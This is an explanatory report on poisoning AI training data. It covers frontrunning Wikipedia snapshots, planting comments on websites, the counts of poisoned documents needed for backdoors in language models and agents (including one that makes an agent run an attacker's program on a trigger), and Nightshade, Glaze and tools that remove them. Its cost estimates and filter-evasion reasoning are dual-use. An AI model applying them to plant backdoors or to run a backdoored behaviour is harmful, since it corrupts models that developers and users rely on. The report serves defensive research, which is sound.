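The lowest results may understate how vulnerable those editions were. The method relies on frequent edits to narrow down when pages were copied. When an edition has few edits, the range of possible times is wide, and the cautious formula counts as failures many edits that might have succeeded. Carlini and colleagues attribute the very low figures for Slovak and Slovenian to this. Their lists of the usual words for "revert" in each language were also incomplete, because they weren't active editors of any edition.

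Models for less common languages often have little text to train on besides Wikipedia. Multilingual BERT, for example, was trained entirely on Wikipedia in 104 languages.

### Randomising or delaying the snapshot

Carlini and colleagues propose two defences, both of which aim to force a false edit to survive longer to get into the published snapshot. In the first, Wikimedia would copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker could not predict when a particular article would be copied. The English snapshot already took nearly a day to produce, so only the order would have to change.

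The paper gives 2.5 hours as the average time English Wikipedia takes to detect vandalism. If the copying is spread evenly over 24 hours, a false edit that lasts 2.5 hours is live for 10.4% of that period (2.5 ÷ 24). The worker would miss it the other 89.6% of the time, which the paper prints as 89.5%.

The remaining 10.4% does not show that random order would be worse than the existing system, because the existing system's 6.5% is a deliberate minimum and the 10.4% assumes that every edit lasts 2.5 hours. In the paper's data, half of the reversions came within five minutes and about a tenth took more than a day. A five-minute edit would have about a 0.35% chance of getting into a randomised snapshot, and an edit that lasted the whole 24 hours would always get in. The 2.5-hour average also looks too low, since the tenth of edits lasting over a day would alone bring the average to at least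 2.4 hours.

In the second defence, Wikimedia would copy each article as before but delay releasing the snapshot so that it could first apply any reversions that trusted moderators made on the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the review period from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators revert in time from 50% to 90%. The nearest military counterpart would be to observe a place repeatedly before accepting what the first image showed.

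Repeated edits work better against random order than against the delay. Someone with several accounts could restore the false text each time a volunteer removed it. If each false edit lasted 2.5 hours, ten edits would keep the article altered throughout the 24-hour snapshot, unless Wikipedia banned the accounts first. With the delay, edits that untrusted accounts make after the copying don't affect the held version, and a trusted moderator can clean it with a single reversion.

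Both defences work badly on pages that few people watch. If a false edit to an obscure article stays up for a week, the order in which articles are copied that day makes no difference, and a one-day hold ends before anyone corrects the edit. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to choose such articles, or languages with few moderators. A longer hold would catch more of these edits, but the snapshot would be more out of date when released.

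More recent data suggest that the English estimate of 90% may not apply across Wikimedia's projects. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, xcollazo (2026), who works on Wikimedia's snapshot software, analysed about 467 million reverted edits on all of Wikimedia's sites since 2001. Editors had reverted 55% of these within 48 hours and 62% within a week, while 13% had lasted more than a year. The figures include every kind of edit that a later one undid, and many were probably not vandalism. On some small Wiktionaries, which are Wikimedia's dictionaries, over 99% of the reversions came in a later calendar month than the original edit, which looks more like bots tidying up old entries than people fighting vandals. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that a two-day hold misses 45% of malicious edits.

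Edits that look valid defeat both defences, because each relies on someone recognising that an edit is bad. Carlini and colleagues give the example of small edits, made over a long period, that influence a model but seem acceptable to human readers. An attacker who can write such edits doesn't need frontrunning, since text that nobody removes will get into the next snapshot regardless of when it was added.

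The defences also depend on moderators, and a crawl of the general web has none. Common Crawl collects pages that site owners can change as they like, without review. Carlini and colleagues leave the details to future work, but they suggest that a developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to alter many of them.

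### Wikimedia's changes in 2026

Wikimedia has since changed how it makes its snapshots. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page on the public site where Wikimedia's engineers track their work, records the main decisions, made at a staff meeting on 12 January 2026. Staff dropped the mid-month snapshot, released files from a new export system and advised users to stop relying on some of the older files in XML, the format in which Wikimedia packages the text. The snapshot due on 20 January did not start, and one user complained that Wikimedia had given no warning.

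An attacker now has 12 opportunities a year instead of 24. But each snapshot stays the newest for about a month, rather than 9 to 19 days, so a false edit that gets in may reach more people who download the latest version.

The pages-articles file, which contains articles, templates and some other pages, is still in the old system. A staff member explained on the same page that only two other sets of files, pages-meta-current and pages-meta-history, were deprecated, and that there was no plan to remove pages-articles. Wikimedia's downloads page doesn't make this distinction. It describes the older XML snapshots as deprecated and tells users to switch to the new exports, so some developers may be moving away from pages-articles unnecessarily.

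The 2022 method might still work for pages-articles, because the snapshot still starts on the 1st and the method needs only finished snapshots and the public list of edits. But the timings may have changed, because Wikimedia has moved the old system to different infrastructure and engineers rewrote much of its scheduling in August 2025 (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Airflow instance 'airflow-test-k8s' looses all XML dumps DAGs intermittently*, 2025). Nobody seems to have published a new measurement. If the workers again run at a steady speed, an attacker could probably learn the new timings from a few monthly snapshots.

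On the 1st of the month, the new export program reads a stored table instead of going through the live articles. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes this table, which is updated daily and holds the latest version of every page on every Wikimedia site. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025) explains that the program handles the large sites one at a time. In a test of the export that contains every past version of each page, the 26 largest sites took almost six days, and English Wikipedia alone took a little over 26 hours.

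Those running times may matter less to an attacker than the old ones did. A false edit has to be in the table when the export program reads it, and the timing of the daily update could decide whether it is. If each update takes in the changes to all pages up to the same moment, an attacker would no longer have to calculate a separate time for each article. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement an Airflow job that runs and publishes the XML dumps* (2023) includes early tests in which engineers set a single cut-off date for an entire site, but it doesn't establish whether the present export of latest versions does the same. The timing could therefore be easier to predict than before, or harder if outsiders can't tell when the table takes in an edit, but nobody appears to have measured this.

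The new system includes checks, but they aren't meant to catch vandalism. Edits normally reach Wikimedia's data store about an hour after someone makes them, and some get lost on the way. Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Dumps 2] Reconciliation mechanism to detect and fetch missing/mismatched revisions* sets out daily and monthly comparisons with a copy of the main database to find and restore missing versions. These could restore a volunteer's lost reversion, but they could just as easily restore a lost false edit. The new files also come with SHA-256 hashes, which Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes as a way to verify downloads, but the hashes can't reveal a false sentence that was already in the table when Wikimedia made the file.

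The export of past versions normally includes false edits that volunteers have reverted, so an attacker does not need to time an edit to reach a developer who trains on the full history. A developer who wants only the latest text has to select the last version of each page, and that selection would still include any false edit that was live at the cut-off.

Developers can also get Wikipedia's text without either set of XML files. Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, offers a dataset of English and French articles prepared for machine learning, which it updated in May 2026. No one seems to have published a measurement of how well an attacker could predict when the dataset's text is collected.

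## How many planted items reach a training set and how many change a model

Buying a domain or timing a Wikipedia edit puts an item where a crawler will collect it. The developer's filters may still remove the item, or it may have no effect on the model. The attacker's workload therefore depends on two numbers. The inclusion probability, p, is the chance that one attempt to plant an item gets it into the final training set. The poison count, n, is the number of planted items in that set. An attacker who needs n items must make about n/p attempts.

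### Comments on other people's websites

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated p for an attacker who posts comments on websites that belong to other people. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

p = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

The researchers took 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and searched their code for comment software, which they found on 3.4% of the pages. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, each a question and answer totalling 37.5 words on average. A program that reduces a web page to its main text kept 71.9% of them. The researchers then applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open collection of training text, and 5.5% of the remaining comments got through.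 This gives

p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%, roughly one attempt in 740.

An attempt here means picking a page at random from the crawl, so most attempts fail because the page has no comment section. A real attacker would skip those pages. Once a comment is on a page, its chance of reaching the training set is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%.

The researchers simulated all of this because posting on live sites could have harmed their users. They tested automated posting on private copies of WordPress, the software on 85% of the pages with comments. All three posting methods worked, but the researchers had set up these copies to accept anonymous comments. Real sites may have spam filters, moderators or compulsory accounts. In a larger scan, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) let visitors post without an account. The 3.4% figure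 includes pages that require an account. If the same proportion holds in the smaller sample, p falls to about 0.03% for an attacker who doesn't register accounts.

The calculation also assumes that a crawler visits after the attacker posts the comment and before anyone deletes it. The Wikipedia attack has the same timing problem, but most websites don't publish a schedule of crawler visits.

### Why advertisements don't work

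Graf and colleagues found that planting text through advertising networks fails, although it looks easier than planting it in comments. These networks let outsiders put text on many websites at once, and the site owner usually doesn't approve each advertisement.

Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, without running the scripts that fill advertising slots. The researchers examined over a million slots on 330,567 pages. About 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

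They then loaded 10,000 pages in an automated browser that did run the scripts. This filled most of the slots, but 76% of them held an iframe, a separate document that the browser isolates from the surrounding page. A crawler that collects the page's own text doesn't collect the text in the iframe. Another 5.6% put text on the page itself, but it was only topic links generated by Google and stray code. An advertiser could therefore show a message to many people without getting any of its text into the training data.

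### What curation removes

The Dolma 3 filters work in three stages. Simple rules about length, repetition, odd symbols and blocked addresses pass 28.8% of the pages with comments. An English-language filter passes 40.4% of those, and a program that scores quality passes 47.1% of the rest. Together, the three stages pass the 5.5% given above. Graf and colleagues also removed duplicate documents, which made no difference to the result.

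These filters remove about 94% of the extracted comments, but not because the comments are malicious. About 6% get through, compared with 7.2% of ordinary comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. The filters assess a whole page, and a short comment barely changes the result. This may be why survival did not rise significantly when the researchers had GPT-4.1 revise the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters.

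An attacker could probably get more comments into the training set by choosing pages carefully. The Dolma filters are public, so anyone can run them on a page before posting there. If the page passes and would still pass with the comment added, the comment only has to survive text extraction, and its chance of reaching the training set could rise from 4% towards 72%. Graf and colleagues leave open how much an attacker could gain by knowing the filters. This would be harder if the developer kept its filters secret.

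Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini, which paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The effect depended on the kind of poison:

| Planted text | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeated instruction | 1.0% |
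| The trigger in a harmful exchange | 6.7% |
| The harmful content of that exchange | 70.0% |
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting text removes odd strings but mostly keeps the meaning, so it defends well against backdoors that need an exact trigger but poorly against false claims in ordinary prose.

Graf and colleagues suggest other defences but don't test them. A developer could strip out comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added user text with suspicion. Stripping out comments would also discard a lot of harmless discussion.

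### One thousand pictures among 400 million

An item that reaches the training set is useful only if it changes the model. Carlini and colleagues tested this for images with OpenCLIP, an open version of the CLIP model, which is trained to match pictures with captions. To classify a picture, the model compares it with the names of 1,000 categories and picks the closest.

The training run used ten target words, such as "apple", and 1,000 LAION-400M images for each word, all hosted on domains that were available to buy. The researchers replaced all 1,000 images for each word with one unrelated picture, so that the model would learn to label that picture with the word. They made the replacements only in their own copy of the data. After training, the model gave the wrong label to six of the ten pictures.

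The same training run included a second set of ten harmless pictures, which the researchers substituted for images whose captions the dataset had marked as unsafe. They wanted the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to block these pictures as obscene. The paper's main text reports success above 90%, but its appendix gives 90%, or nine of the ten pictures.

One thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M, although the whole run contained about 20,000 replacements. The researchers trained only one model because each run is expensive, and they did not try smaller numbers, so the minimum could be below 1,000. Each attack changed the model's answer for only one known picture, and making the model misread every photograph of a type of object might need far more images. The 1,000 planted images were copies of one picture, so a developer who removed duplicates after downloading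 would probably have deleted nearly all of them.

### The 250-document result

The best-known count of poisoned items comes from experiments on language models, which developers train in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text in an enormous collection taken mostly from the web. In fine-tuning, or post-training, it learns from smaller, selected datasets to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

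Researchers used to describe pretraining attacks by poison rate, often 0.1% of the data. For a large model, that is an impractical amount of text to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poison as the dataset grows.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Half of the models, including all of the largest, trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest size. The other half were smaller models trained on either 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers placed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random points in the training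 data. They then gave each finished model ordinary text with and without the trigger, and measured how much less predictable the trigger made its continuation.

With 250 planted documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a 22-fold difference that had little effect on the result.

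Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, another open model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time, even when the amount of clean data varied a hundredfold.

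However, the number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. In a test with GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers made each training step smaller. In Pythia, poisoned examples that were packed closely together worked less well than the same number spread out. The researchers suspect that poison must appear in a certain number of separate training steps to change a model.

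### Combining the two numbers

If an attacker needs 250 documents and p is 0.13%, the calculation is

n/p = 250 / 0.00134 ≈ 186,000 pages

Only 3.4% of those pages would have comments, so the attacker would post about 6,300 comments. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could easily handle this number.

The example combines results for two different kinds of poison. The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 37.5-word comment has about 50. Supplying as many tokens as 250 of those documents would take about 8,400 comments, which at the same p means trying over six million pages, or posting about 210,000 comments. Nobody seems to have tested whether the number of documents or the amount of poisoned text matters more. The 250 documents also contained gibberish, and rewriting would remove nearly all of it. The figure of 186,000 pages is therefore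 a rough guide to scale, and nobody has shown that such an attack works from start to finish.

### What planted comments did to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained their own models on comment-style poison. They wrote questions and answers that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, they mixed 40 of these texts into the pretraining data, repeating them until they made up a chosen share of the tokens. They tested how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's company than to the same answer with the names swapped. A clean model did so a little over half the time.

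The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, averaged over the three pairs. The last column gives the effect of the highest dose after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on example conversations).

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
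| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

These results partly support the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training data. Each model saw about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million model at 0.001% saw similar amounts of poison, about 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. Their shifts were also similar, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, despite the tenfold difference in rate. Other comparisons fit less well. The 150-million model at 0.01% shifted by 16.0 points, while the 1.3-billion model shifted by 11.2 after seeing only slightly less poison.

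Even the lowest rate, 0.001%, is about 520,000 tokens for the largest model, or roughly 10,000 comments that survived curation.

Instruction tuning then removed most of the effect, although the tuning data had nothing to do with the companies. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Poison without labels such as "Q:" and "A:", which is harder to filter out, worked just as well before tuning but left no measurable effect in the largest model afterwards. With only 20 test questions per pair of companies, the remaining shifts of one to three points are hard to distinguish from chance.

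### Clean training after the poison

Souly and colleagues kept poisoned documents in the training data until the end of pretraining, then measured their gibberish backdoor without the usual post-training. Their other experiments suggest that further training on clean data weakens a backdoor.

When researchers continued training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the language switch slowly became less reliable. How fast it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poison, and they couldn't explain why. In Llama, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

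Training directly against the behaviour worked much faster. The researchers trained the German-switching models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. Between 50 and 100 of these examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly removed it from Pythia. But a defender can only do this after guessing what the hidden behaviour is.

Later work gives conflicting results. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time after fine-tuning on data that was 2% poisoned, but was then switched off by clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor planted during pretraining survived clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning almost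 intact. One difference is that Hu and colleagues planted the backdoor much earlier. They also used documents that stated the backdoor's rule as a fact in ordinary prose. Documents that demonstrated the rule in sample conversations worked far less well, and the researchers suggest that later training overwrites a habit more easily than a belief.

### Harder behaviours need more poison

Producing gibberish and switching to German are simple changes. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that more complex behaviour might need more data. Hu and colleagues tested a harder case, using agents that write commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program whenever the trigger appeared.

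When poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 documents, the agent using the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests. On a single try, the rate was 51%. The trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols instead, the 32-try rate was 10.5%.

With 250 documents, the attack never worked in any of the five tested combinations of model size and trigger. With 2,500 documents, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command for 1.4% of requests, using the rare-string trigger and 32 tries. With 50,000 documents and the same trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. These low-dose results show that 250 documents are not enough for every attack, but each comes from one training run, so they are too erratic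 to show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this behaviour.

*SilentCall* (2026) tested a hidden tool call, another kind of agent action, by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different mixtures of poisoned and clean data. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The number needed may stay nearly constant as clean data grows but differ greatly between behaviours.

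### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data helps the attacker. People usually expect it to dilute the poison or make no difference.

Researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and using twenty times as many poisoned lists raised the rate to 4% at most.

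The explanation they propose is that the poison alone is ambiguous. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so the model can connect the hidden trait with the task and ignore the name. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. For n poisoned and m clean examples, the share of the trait that the model shows when it sees the trigger is

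L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(b + s·m))

Here s measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, and b and c are constants. With the researchers' illustrative values (b = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give L ≈ 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. As m grows, the last term disappears and L depends only on n. This is one possible reason the count could matter more than the share.

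The effect has limits. With 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the backdoor. The effect also weakened when poisoned examples were so rare that a typical training step contained none. Unrelated clean data did not produce the German backdoor.

Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in a small image classifier for handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The trained model classified 9.8% of patched images of other digits as 7. After they added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, that rate rose to 60.5%. The patch worked on the digits 0 to 4 almost every time, with or without the extra data, so the clean images spread the backdoor to digits the attacker had never poisoned.

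A developer curating data might test a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone, find nothing wrong, and add the batch to a large clean dataset, where it could create a backdoor.

### General degradation may depend on the poison rate

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned language models with clean ones of the same design and measured how much worse they predicted ordinary text. The relative damage Δ roughly followed a power law,

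Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where ε is the poison rate and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a fixed number of planted items sits in a growing dataset, ε falls and so does the damage, provided that C and a stay the same. For a = 1, the 22-fold dilution in Souly and colleagues' experiments would cut the damage to a twenty-second. The near-constant count therefore probably doesn't apply to general degradation.

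In practice C and a changed with model size and training time, so the formula doesn't give a single forecast. Halder and colleagues studied the exponent a in a simplified, exactly solvable model. In that model, a number q sets the rate at which extreme values in the data become less common, and a larger q means fewer of them. When clean data is scarce relative to what the model has to learn, a = q/(q + 2). When clean data is plentiful, a = 2 − 2/q. For q = 2, these give 1/2 and 1, so a hundredfold dilution would reduce the damage tenfold in the scarce case and a hundredfold in the plentiful one. With scarce data, some parts of the model are trained on only a few clean examples, which can't outweigh a single poisoned one.

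The exact results apply to a form of linear regression, and extending them to language models requires further assumptions. The language-model runs also used higher poison rates than backdoor experiments do, and the researchers leave very low rates to future work.

### What small models cannot show

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the agents had at most 4 billion. Hu and colleagues describe frontier models, the most capable available, as orders of magnitude larger. Their attack became more successful with every increase in model size, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, larger models generally lost more of the poison's effect during instruction tuning. The two groups planted different behaviours and used different post-training, so it isn't clear which trend would continue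 in larger models.

These experiments also left out a phase that commercial developers increasingly add between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which they give more weight to high-quality data. According to Hu and colleagues, nobody knows how this phase changes the effect of poisoned data. The 5.5% survival rate comes from one public set of filters, and a company's private filters could be stricter or looser.

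Hu and colleagues' 250 documents had no effect on agents with up to 4 billion parameters, but this does not show that larger models are safe, because they might learn the same rule from fewer examples. Their backdoor was also a single fixed command. They did not test whether poisoned pretraining data could make a coding agent write a different hidden flaw into each program, which would require a more capable model.

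## Poisoning tools used by artists and website owners

Artists and website owners already use poisoning tools, mostly to discourage developers from training on their work without permission. They put altered pictures and pages on sites they control and wait for crawlers to collect them.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Ben Zhao's computer science group at the University of Chicago makes the two best-known tools for artists. Both add a perturbation to a picture, a small change to its pixels that people barely notice but that affects how a model processes it. The tools are meant for different kinds of training.

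Glaze, which the group released in March 2023, protects an individual artist's style. Someone can copy a style by fine-tuning a trained image generator on a few of the artist's works. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* gives the example of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy artist whose name people enter up to 150,000 times a month on the image generator Midjourney. Glaze alters the features of an image that a model associates with style, so that a model might read a watercolour portrait as Cubist. A model fine-tuned on the altered images then learns the wrong style.

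Nightshade, which followed in January 2024, targets base models, the large general-purpose generators that companies train on pictures from across the web. It damages what a model learns about a concept, such as "dog", and could affect everyone who uses the base model, whereas Glaze spoils only one copyist's version. Nightshade doesn't hide an artist's style, so the University of Chicago's *Download Nightshade* (2024) advises artists who fear imitation not to post pictures treated with Nightshade alone.

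### How Nightshade alters a picture

The simplest way to damage a model's concept of "dog" is to post pictures of cats with captions about dogs, but a person can detect the mismatch, and so can a program that compares pictures with captions. Nightshade avoids a visible mismatch by using a clean-label attack, in which the picture still looks like a dog and the caption correctly calls it one.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) builds the poisoned pictures in three steps. It first selects ordinary pictures of dogs whose captions are closest in meaning to "dog", because a caption mainly about something else would teach the model little about dogs. Next, it uses an image generator to make pictures of an unrelated concept, such as a cat. Finally, it adjusts the pixels of each dog picture until the picture's features are close to those of a cat picture. Features are a list of numbers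 that describe a picture's content, produced by a part of an image model called a feature extractor.

The last step is an optimisation problem. The program looks for the perturbation δ that gives

minimum D(F(x + δ), F(xₐ)), subject to |δ| < p

Here x is the dog picture, xₐ is the cat picture, F is the feature extractor and D is the distance between two sets of features. The limit p is the most the picture may visibly change, as measured by LPIPS, a score designed to reflect how different two pictures look to people. A lower p hides the perturbation better but leaves the features closer to those of a dog.

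A model trained on the poisoned pictures receives the caption "dog" paired with cat-like features. After enough of these pairs, it draws cats when a user asks for dogs. Generated cat pictures make the attack more efficient because they are typical examples that resemble one another, so each poisoned picture pushes the model in much the same direction. Randomly chosen cat photographs with the wrong label would push it in many directions, and some of the effect would cancel out.

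The perturbation is sometimes visible. MediaNama (2024) reported the developers' warning that it is easier to see in artwork with flat colours and smooth backgrounds.

Dataset builders who replace web captions with AI-generated ones might weaken Nightshade, depending on how the captioning model describes the altered pictures. If Nightshade has given a picture of a dog the features of a cat, a caption about a cat would match those features and the attack would fail, but the correct caption, "dog", would leave the harmful mismatch in place.

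### Concept sparsity

In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues point out that a huge dataset may contain relatively few pictures of any one thing, which they call concept sparsity. An attacker who wants to damage the concept "dragon" therefore has to compete only with the pictures of dragons and similar creatures. Researchers had generally thought that an attacker would have to supply up to 20% of a training set, which is impossible with billions of pictures.

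The researchers measured this in LAION-Aesthetic, a dataset of about 600 million captioned images. More than 92% of the concepts in its captions each appeared with fewer than 240,000 images, or 0.04% of the total. Ten words that people often use on Midjourney were also rare, each appearing in the captions of 0.07% of the images on average.

### What the tests found

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four image generators. They trained one from scratch on a million images from the Conceptual Captions dataset. The other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, were pretrained models that they trained further on 100,000 clean images plus the poison. About 100 Nightshade images were enough to make a model draw the wrong thing for a chosen concept, compared with 500 to 1,000 ordinary images with mismatched captions.

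The damage also spread to related concepts. Poison aimed at "dog", for example, also affects "puppy" and "wolf", because a model stores similar concepts close together (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025, *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*). Zhao says in *Poisoning the machine* that once attackers have poisoned 500 prompts, a model can produce only random pixels.

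These results come from small training runs. The word "dragon" appears in 0.049% of LAION-Aesthetic captions, so 100,000 random images from that dataset would include about 49 captioned with the word. A hundred poisoned dragon images would outnumber them about two to one. The finished models had already learned about dragons from earlier training, but a company that trains a new model would mix the poison with all of its clean dragon images at once. Poisoning 500 concepts with 100 images each would take 50,000 poisoned images, half as many as the clean images in the update.

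The researchers found that the number of poisoned pictures needed grew linearly with the amount of clean data, and was about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. Making each poisoned picture took an average of 94 seconds on a single graphics processor. The table applies both figures to three words in the whole of LAION-Aesthetic.

| Word | Share of captions | Images | 2% of those images | Computing time |
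|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | 0.22% | 1,320,000 | 26,400 | 29 days |
| dragon | 0.049% | 294,000 | 5,880 | 6.4 days |
| alien | 0.0087% | 52,200 | 1,044 | 27 hours |

The last two columns extend the 2% rule far beyond the datasets in the experiments. Their figures are probably too low, because they count only images with the exact word in the caption, while the rule covers all related images. Even so, the attack would take little computing. It would be harder to find 5,880 suitable dragon pictures, post them where crawlers will collect them and get them through curation. One artist is unlikely to have that many, so Nightshade needs many artists to attack the same concept, preferably by pushing it towards the same wrong concept.

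This linear growth contrasts with the finding by Souly and colleagues that about 250 documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. One likely reason is that their trigger rarely appears in clean text, so more clean text doesn't counteract the poison. Nightshade has no trigger, so its poisoned images have to outweigh all the ordinary pictures of dragons that teach the model the correct meaning of "dragon".

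### Detecting and removing the perturbation

Developers can also clean the pictures before training. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented a program that finds Nightshade's perturbation and removes it. In the paper's tests, the program flagged 99.98% of the pictures treated with Nightshade and no untreated ones. It also works on Glaze and several other tools.

LightShed depends on the tools being available for anyone to download. A researcher can run Nightshade on any collection of clean pictures and compare each picture before and after. The difference is the perturbation, so the researcher can make as many training examples as needed. A defender who couldn't obtain the attacker's tool would not have these before-and-after pairs.

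Martin and colleagues explain how the program uses them. It trains a neural network to ignore what a picture shows and reproduce only the perturbation. When someone gives it a new picture, the network estimates the perturbation, δ̂, and the program measures how much information the estimate contains. If the amount is above a threshold, the program flags the picture and subtracts the estimate:

cleaned picture = treated picture − δ̂

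This works because the perturbations have a structure. Martin and colleagues found that Glaze and Nightshade leave regular patterns that follow the shapes in a picture, and that applying one protection after another makes these patterns easier to detect. The Chicago group's advice to use Glaze along with Nightshade may therefore protect an artist's style but make the poison easier to find.

*GLEAN* (Kim and Woo, 2024), an earlier attack on Glaze, used the same weakness. Kim and Woo trained a small network to clean Glazed images, using 100,000 AI-generated artworks that they had run through Glaze. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on original, Glazed and cleaned works by Doré, Rembrandt and Van Gogh, and asked 20 volunteers which imitations best captured each style. The volunteers chose imitations based on Glazed works 9% to 20% of the time, compared with 36% to 43% for cleaned works and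 41% to 51% for the originals. The survey was small, but it suggests that cleaning restored most of the information needed to imitate a style.

Kim and Woo also had trouble making their training examples because Glaze ran only on Windows and Mac computers and couldn't be controlled by a script. They estimated that processing a large collection of human paintings would take one graphics processor four to seven months, so they used smaller AI-generated pictures instead. They asked the Glaze team for a ready-made dataset or a version that could run on cloud computers, but got no reply. Making a public tool hard to automate slows this kind of attack but doesn't prevent it.

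More recent image models can remove some perturbations without any examples. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to ordinary image-editing models with instructions such as "Denoise the image". This worked against a wide range of protections, including Mist, another tool against style copying. They did not test Glaze or Nightshade.

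The same researchers found that LightShed performed poorly on Mist. They taught an image generator to draw cats using either untouched pictures or pictures cleaned by LightShed, then showed 15 people pairs of the results. Participants preferred the images based on untouched pictures more than 85% of the time. The sample was small, but the result suggests that LightShed's nearly perfect score on Nightshade doesn't extend to every tool. GPT-4o did much better, though the researchers used it on only some of the pictures in certain tests because of its price.

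The computation needed for cleaning matters more to users with many pictures. Someone copying one artist's work needs to clean perhaps a few dozen pictures and can run a computationally demanding model on each. The developer of a base model may have billions of pictures, and would need a detector that uses little computation to decide which ones to clean.

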